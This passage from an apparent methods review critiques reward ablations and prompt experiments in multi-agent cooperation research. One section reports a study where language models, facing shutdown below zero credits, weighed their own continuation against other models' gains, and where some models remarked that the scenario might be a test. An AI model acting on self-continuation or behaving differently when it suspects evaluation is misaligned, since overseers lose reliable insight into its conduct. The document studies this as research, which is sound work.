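which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the constructed ablation, the standard deviation across runs is about 0.37. An effect of 0.32 then needs about 21 runs per arm, and an effect of 0.16 needs about 84. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, stresses that the standard deviation must come from independent runs, not from fluctuations within a run.

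The numbers are similar when the outcome is the share of runs that reach high cooperation. If a run's true chance of high cooperation is 80% with the component and 40% without it, five runs per arm give p < 0.05 only about 14% of the time. The team needs about 28 runs per arm to raise that to 80%. If the component raises the chance of high cooperation only from 60% to 80%, the team needs about 91 runs per arm.

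Very small experiments can't reach significance, however clear the result. Zheng and colleagues point out that with three runs against three, the lowest possible p-value in an exact two-sided permutation test is 0.10. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), a study of ways to govern populations of language-model agents, had five runs per arm. On several measures, every run in one arm scored above every run in another, which gave p = 0.0079, but this was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons.

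Small pilots can also make runs look more alike than they are. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results. This is especially likely when populations end in one of two states. If 80% end in the high state, three pilot runs will all end there 51% of the time and show no spread.

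### What to report

Reporting in this field has been patchy. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that 53 of the 75 papers in its main sample reported their independent runs. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) found that papers still often left out any measure of uncertainty.

For a reward ablation, the most useful figure shows each run's final cooperation as a separate point, grouped by arm. Krishnamachari recommends individual points for up to about 20 runs, and violin plots, which show the shape of the distribution, when it may have two peaks. The text should give each arm's average cooperation and share of runs above the cut-off, along with a 95% interval for the difference between the arms. Separate intervals for each arm are a poor substitute because they can overlap even when the difference is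 significant.

The interquartile mean is a common summary, but it is unsuitable for two-state populations. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging, to limit the influence of unusual seeds. In the constructed ablation, it gives 0.90 for the full model and 0.34 for the ablated one, which raises the estimated effect from 0.32 to 0.56. If instead all 20 full-model runs and 15 of the 20 ablated runs ended in the high state, it would give 0.90 for both arms and hide the five ablated runs that collapsed.

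A team should also decide before training what would justify excluding a run, and report how many runs it excluded. A crash or a numerical error can be a valid reason, but if the component makes crashes more common, that effect is worth reporting. A run in which the population collapses into defection is a result, and excluding it would bias the comparison.

The ablation should cover a range of payoff strengths and component weights and report the share of cooperative runs at each combination. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) maps 15 × 15 combinations of learning rates in this way, mostly with ten seeds each, and shows the fraction of seeds that produce a travelling pattern. Ten seeds are enough to locate a sharp boundary but too few to compare neighbouring combinations reliably. The team can add runs near the boundary once it is located.

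Finally, the team should set the smallest effect it cares about before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can't conclude that a component is unnecessary, because a non-significant difference may only reflect too few runs. Krishnamachari's rule is to call two systems equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. Under this rule, if 80% of populations cooperate with or without the component, the team needs about 340 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the shares differ by less than 10 percentage points. With a margin of 20 points, it needs about 84 runs per arm.

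## Judging published claims

Six questions are enough to judge most published studies of this kind:

1. What did the researchers claim?
2. What did they remove or add?
3. What else changed at the same time?
4. Which arms are missing?
5. How many independent runs did they train?
6. Given those answers, what does the evidence support?

A study with serious gaps usually still establishes something, though often a narrower claim than the one in its abstract.

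### Early practice

In early examples of this approach, Hughes and colleagues (2018) added inequity aversion to selfish agents, and Jaques and colleagues (2019) added social influence. Both groups compared the result with a selfish baseline. This comparison tests whether the added component is sufficient for cooperation in that setting, but not whether it is necessary in a richer reward.

Both studies also have a strength that some later ones lack. Their reward components refer only to unequal earnings or to influence over others, not to cooperation, so when cooperation appears, agents must have found it as a way of getting something else.

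Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retested the 2018 inequity-averse agent with PPO and eight new seeds per condition. In Clean Up, the groups collected these numbers of apples per episode:

| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 373 | 248 | 313 |
| Inequity-averse | 820 | 964 | 345 |
| Difference | 447 | 716 | 32 |

The component clearly helped groups of three and five but made almost no difference to groups of seven. The result also depended on the component's weight. With five agents and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs.

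In Harvest, the inequity-averse groups had an average return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish groups. Returns that low are possible only if agents keep firing at each other, since a hit takes 50 points from the target. But the 95% interval around the average is ±4,576, which is the width that one run near −15,500 and seven runs near zero would produce. So probably no run had a return near the average. It seems that most groups nearly stopped harvesting and one fought constantly.

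The retest shows that the effect of inequity aversion varies a lot between settings. It doesn't refute the 2018 findings, because its maps, algorithm and weights were different.

### Cooperating without seeing others' rewards

The main claim of Mohamed and colleagues is that agents can learn to cooperate without observing one another's rewards. An inequity-averse agent normally needs to know what the others earn. Here, each agent fits a model to its own rewards and then applies it to what it sees the others do, estimating what it would have earned in their place. It learns from

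u_i = r_i + F(x_i1, …, x_iN),

where r_i is agent i's own reward and x_ij is its running estimate of how well agent j is doing. The researchers tried three versions of the social term F. One is pure benevolence, a weight times the others' average x. Another mixes the agent's own outcome with the others' in a fixed ratio. The third is inequity aversion,

F = −α × average of max(x_ij − x_ii, 0) − β × average of max(x_ii − x_ij, 0),

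where the averages are over the other agents, α is the weight on envy and β is the weight on guilt.

A second method leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to adjust how strongly each action counts in the policy update. An optional look-ahead adds what agent i would expect to earn from now on if it were in agent j's position.

The study therefore contains three different removals. Selfish agents lack the whole social term. Other arms differ in whether agents use estimates or true rewards, or in whether they have the look-ahead. The results for five agents in Clean Up and seven in Harvest include:

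| What agents learn from | Clean Up, group return | Clean Up, poorest agent | Harvest, group return | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |

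In a third game, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents earned about zero, while inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead earned 17 in every run.

The arms fit the main claim well, because a claim about sufficiency needs only a population with the estimates and one without any social term. The team chose its settings on three tuning seeds, froze them, and reported results from eight new seeds. It also reported the poorest agent's return, which shows that the most productive group in Clean Up left one agent with nothing. The claim is limited, though, because agents still see everyone's observations and actions during training.

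A second claim is weaker. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true rewards, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards hindered them. But the agents with estimates also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return. Without it they would have collected about 680 apples, fewer than the 964 collected by agents with true rewards, so the advantage seems to come from the look-ahead. An arm with both true rewards and the look-ahead could settle this, but the comparison lacks one.

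The researchers did run all four combinations in a version of Clean Up where each agent sees only a small window of the map:

| | No look-ahead | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |

Here the look-ahead destroyed cooperation whichever source of reward was used. Ablating the same component would therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on how much of the map agents can see. The table is good evidence that the look-ahead, rather than poor estimates, caused the collapse. It is weaker evidence about the gap between 573 and 111, because the two arms used different weights.

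The Harvest results show why a control for the size of the reward is useful. Mohamed and colleagues included agents whose extra term only rescales their own reward, without regard to others. Groups of these agents earned 302, compared with 211 for selfish groups, and ate their apples more than twice as late on average. Benevolent agents earned 205 more than selfish agents but only 114 more than this control, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 212. Inequity aversion with estimates did worse than the control. Without the control, a reader would have credited concern for others with an improvement that rescaling an agent's own reward can produce.

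The tidiest ablation in the study concerns which agents bear the burden of cooperation. In Escape Room, the same agents normally pull the lever in every episode. The team gave each agent a ledger that tracks everyone's returns over past episodes and discounts the agent's gains when it has been ahead. For inequity-averse groups of five, the ledger was the only difference between the arms. Agents shared the lever role in all eight runs with the ledger and in none of the eight without it. The group's return fell to 77% of the best possible total when the ledger was added.

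Mohamed and colleagues then tested whether the return fell because agents decide independently when to pull. Each agent pulled at the first step with probability 0.35. If the choices were independent, exactly three of the five would pull 18% of the time, which matches the observed share. This match is stronger evidence for a mechanism than the fall in return alone, because the explanation predicts a specific number that could have been wrong.

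### Rewards that contain the outcome

The ledger penalises agents for being ahead, and the study measures how evenly they share. When a reward component depends on the measured outcome like this, an ablation can show that the incentive works, but it reveals little about why agents would share evenly without it.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, provide a clear case. Their agents schedule household appliances, and electricity costs more when many households use it at once. In the simplest version, two households each choose between their preferred time and another time. A household's cost is:

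| | Other uses preferred time | Other moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Use preferred time | 1 | 0 |
| Move away | 1 + p | 2 + p |

Here p is the inconvenience of moving, between 0 and 1. Using the preferred time is less inconvenient whatever the other household does, so both use it and each has a total inconvenience of 1. If they took turns moving, each would average (1 + p)/2, or 0.75 when p = 0.5.

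Perera and colleagues add a bonus that an agent receives only if three conditions hold: it has given something up to cooperate, its own cost is below average, and the population's cost is below average. They chose these conditions so that the bonus rewards cooperation only when both sides cooperate. Its size is

Ω × cost of cooperation / the agent's cost for the episode,

where Ω is a large constant and the cost of cooperation is how much more the agent paid than it would have by responding selfishly. In the learning experiments, the agent's actual cost has a weight of 0.01 in what it minimises, and the bonus has a weight of 0.99.

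Agents learned to take turns, and total costs fell, only when the reward included the bonus. This is useful to anyone designing such agents, since learners can fail to find even a highly rewarded behaviour. But almost any theory of learning predicts that agents will cooperate more if nearly all their reward comes from cooperating, so the ablation can't distinguish between those theories.

Reward components differ in how directly they refer to cooperation:

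| Component | What changes the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Energy bonus | Cooperation by both sides |
| Local cooperation reward in MAPPO-LCR | The number of cooperators nearby, including the agent itself |
| Reputation penalty in Clean Up | Cleaning less than the group average |
| Bonus in the punishment-combination study | Punishing a defector |
| Inequity aversion | Unequal earnings |
| Social influence | Changing what others do |

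A fall in cooperation is expected after removing a component near the top. It is more informative for a component near the bottom, because agents had to discover that cooperation would help. The reputation penalty is an intermediate case because it refers to cleaning but is zero when nobody cleans, so it doesn't simply reward agents for cleaning. LR2 is harder to place because its agents learn for themselves what earns a good reputation.

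Perera and colleagues do at least leave the bonus out of their measure of success, which counts only energy costs and inconvenience.

Experimental arms that change part of the bonus would be more informative than one that deletes all of it. The team could pay agents for moving away whether or not the others cooperate, to test whether the bonus needs to depend on both sides. It could also drop each of the three conditions in turn, or replay bonuses of the same size from another run. Stopping the bonus after agents have learned to take turns would show whether turn-taking lasts without it.

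### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The energy study is more informative about equilibrium selection. In the repeated version of the game, another round follows with probability δ. Perera and colleagues concentrate on three strategies. One always uses the preferred time. The other two copy the opponent's previous move, but one starts at the preferred time and the other starts by moving away from it. When the two copying strategies play each other, they take turns using the preferred time until the game ends.

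Turn-taking is an equilibrium if p < δ, a condition that p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51 just meet. Both households always using their preferred time is also an equilibrium. To see which one learners would reach, the researchers simulated two populations in which better-performing strategies spread, starting from 1,000 random mixtures. Without the bonus, most simulations ended with everyone using the preferred time. With the bonus (Ω = 100), they ended in turn-taking. The set of pure equilibria was the same with and without the bonus.

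The study's cost formulas explain the difference. If everyone else starts at the preferred time, a household that starts by moving away benefits only if its opponent then copies it. At δ = 0.51, this opening benefits the household only if more than 97% of the other population are copiers. The bonus lowers that threshold to about 0.5%. Turn-taking was always possible, but without the bonus almost no starting mixture led to it. Raising δ to 0.95 has a similar but smaller effect. It lowers the threshold to about 10% without the bonus, and more of the simulations without the bonus then ended in turn-taking.

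This reading applies only when δ is above 0.5. Perera and colleagues also report cooperation at very low values of δ, where turn-taking is not an equilibrium of the original game. At those values, the bonus creates the incentive to take turns instead of helping agents find an existing equilibrium.

The evidence from learning agents is weaker. The researchers say only that they averaged over a "sufficiently large number of runs", so readers can't judge how reliable the averages are or whether some runs failed. The 1,000 simulations don't help, because they apply a formula to different starting mixtures and involve no training.

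The study includes a useful test of partial removal, in which only one of the two populations had the bonus. Both populations ended up with lower costs than when neither had it. At low δ, the population without the bonus gained more, because the agents with it were more likely to move away first. Comparing the two populations only within this mixed setting would therefore make the bonus look like a disadvantage.

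### What changing a prompt can identify

Outsiders can rarely run a reward ablation on a commercial language model, because they can't edit its training reward and train it again. They can change the payoffs described in the prompt, what the model knows about the other players, or the rules of the game. One advantage of these experiments over a reward ablation is that they use the same trained model in every arm, so it can't compensate by learning a different way to cooperate.

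Suppose a model shares credits with another model 40% of the time, but 70% of the time when a sentence added to the prompt says that its choices will be public. If the researchers assigned the two prompts at random, the added sentence caused the 30-percentage-point rise. This result doesn't show that the model's training reward included anything about reputation. The model might have learned from human writing that people behave better in public, or guessed what the experimenter wanted.

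A reward changes the policy during training, whereas a payoff stated in a prompt is information that the model may or may not act on. Even a thousand responses from one model count as only one observation of how a training method affects cooperation.

### Cooperation valued for itself and cooperation that pays

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, try to learn as much as possible from changes to the prompt. They ask whether a model cooperates because it values the other model's welfare or because cooperation serves its own goals. Observing that a model gives up credits to help another doesn't answer this, since it may expect a favour in return or think the other model will use the credits towards the same ends. They propose four ways of separating the explanations:

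| What the researcher does | Informative result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Changes whether cooperation can pay, for example by making choices public | A change in behaviour suggests that self-interest plays a part | Publicity doesn't change how much the model cares about the other |
| Offers the other model something with little practical use, such as tasks it prefers | Cooperation suggests concern for the other | Preferred tasks really have little practical use |
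| Changes the description of the other model without changing how useful cooperation is | A change in behaviour suggests concern for the other | The two descriptions are equivalent in practical terms |
| Changes the description so that cooperation becomes more or less useful | No change is evidence against self-interest | Two opposite effects don't cancel |

The last two tests can be inconclusive. If behaviour stays the same in the third test, the model may give equal weight to both partners, or no weight to either. If behaviour changes in the fourth, either explanation could be right.

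In the experiment, a model chose between two packages of tasks for itself and another model. Each model paid 10 credits per round to keep running and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The researchers tested GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 with seven descriptions of the other model and in three settings: private choices, public choices, and a prompt that described a repeated evaluation.

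One comparison changed a single term in the prompt, calling the other model either Sol's "own continuation" or a "fork". Both versions described it as an instance with the same weights and context. Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder treat this as evidence of concern for others that depends on how close the other seems. It could also be an unusual kind of self-interest, if Sol treats a continuation as itself. The researchers point out that models may not clearly distinguish self from other, and when they don't, the test can't separate the two explanations.

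Making choices public led Sol to value other models' credits more highly and to give up more of its preferred tasks, so reputation seems to matter to it. GLM behaved in broadly the same way. Fable cooperated with nearly every partner in private and changed little in public, and Perrault and Wilder conclude that self-interest explains little of its cooperation. But Fable was already close to the maximum on several measures, so a fairer test would use choices hard enough that it cooperated only about half the time in private.

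The prompt in the repeated-evaluation setting changed too many things at once. It told models that they were in an evaluation, that it would run many times, and that their reward was the credits they accumulated. Sol and GLM then cooperated less. Perrault and Wilder infer that when these models cooperate with copies of themselves, their reason is not that copies are predictable. But the models may have just followed the stated objective. An arm that stated the objective but described a single interaction would help separate these explanations.

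The settings also affected how often models mentioned that the scenario might be a test. GLM did so in 19% of responses when choices were private, 27% when public and 46% in the repeated evaluation. Refusals are a problem in the cell where Fable's choices were public and the other model was its own continuation. Fable refused 43 of 48 requests to choose whether to accept its own shutdown, leaving only five answers.

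Perrault and Wilder state the assumption behind each test and compare tests with different assumptions, which is the study's main strength. The results support the claim that these three models respond differently to the same incentives in this scenario. The evidence that publicity affects Sol and GLM is fairly direct, but it is less certain whether any of the models values another model's welfare. Perrault and Wilder present the results as an illustration of the method and expect them to carry over poorly to other settings.

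### Comparing institutions with no institution

Researchers can also change the rules of the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models four social dilemmas, first as one-off games and then with an institution that could support cooperation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. In the reputation arms, partners change but players see each other's histories. A mediator chooses actions for players who delegate to it. Contracts let players agree to pay one another based on their actions.

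The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones:

| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not available |
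| Reputation, including histories of past partners | 0.23 | Not available |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The baseline is the study's greatest strength. Without it, a payoff of 0.32 under reputation could mean either that reputation helps or that the models would have cooperated that much anyway. Because the same models play under every institution, differences in payoff between institutions can't be due to differences between the agents.

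Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each type of institution can support full cooperation as an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires that players be likely enough to play again. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the experiment partly measures which equilibrium players reach, as in the energy game.

Each arm adds a whole institution, so the comparison can't show which part of the institution matters. Repetition adds both more rounds and a memory of earlier ones. An arm with repeated rounds but no history would separate the two. Under contracts, players can pay each other to cooperate, so the payoff again includes the outcome. The models contribute the ability to propose, approve and use a good contract. The study tests each institution alone, so it can't show whether reputation, for example, would add anything to contracts.

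The instructions also limit the conclusion, because they tell every model to maximise its own points. The experiment can show whether cooperation can emerge when it earns a model more points, but not whether models value cooperation for itself. The researchers ran each combination of models three times, so they rely on results pooled across many combinations. The six models include two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

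The study's evidence about mechanism counts against the standard explanation, which is that reputation supports cooperation because players expect future partners to reward it. If so, cooperation should increase with the chance of another round. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied that chance in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation was higher when the chance was lower. Across the games, models were also less cooperative towards partners who had just cooperated than towards partners with no history. Seeing histories raised payoffs above the baseline, but apparently not through the mechanism the theory describes.

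### Similar averages, different rules

Researchers in this field often argue that if simulated agents reproduce human cooperation, they probably cooperate for similar reasons. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this by repeating a large human experiment with language models. In a network of more than 600 players, each player played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. They tried nine open-weight models and chose a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation over time was closest to the human data.

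As with people, cooperation among the models fell early and then levelled off, at similar levels on two quite different networks. Individual behaviour was less similar:

| Fixed network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, models | Spread between people | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Uneven network | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

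The spread is the standard deviation of how often each player cooperated. On the grid, some people cooperated much more than others, while the models all cooperated at nearly the same rate.

In a sharper test, the researchers compared how likely people and models were to cooperate next for each share of neighbours who had cooperated in the last round. On the grid, when the player had just cooperated, the models' probabilities typically differed from people's by about 0.40. When the player had just defected, the models responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. These response curves were consistent across 20 repetitions.

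Replacing a fifth of the models with players that chose at random brought the grid's round-to-round changes closer to the human ones and reduced the error after cooperation from 0.40 to 0.26. This mixed population fitted some of the data better, but its decision rules still differed from people's.

The aggregate match is weaker than it seems because the researchers picked the best of nine models using the same human data from the grid, and that model's average cooperation was still 0.08 to 0.09 too low on the fixed networks. The comparison is valuable mainly because it includes individual behaviour, which most attempts to match human averages would not have checked.

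Two populations with the same average cooperation can respond differently to the same change. In a constructed example, every agent in one large population cooperates with probability 0.3, whatever its neighbours do. In another, each agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the last round, and 30% cooperate at the start. Both average about 0.3. If agents that always cooperate replace a tenth of each population, average cooperation in the first rises to 0.37. In the second it keeps rising towards 1, because the new cooperators influence their neighbours, who influence others.

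The same caution applies when researchers train agents with a social reward and compare them with people. In the Clean Up reputation study, both people and agents cleaned more when others could identify them, but only the agents took turns much more than chance would predict. When a reputation reward produces human-like levels of cooperation, this is evidence that such a motive could be enough to produce them. To argue that people share the motive, researchers would need to show that people and agents also respond alike to changes in how many of their neighbours cooperate, for example, or in whether anyone is watching.
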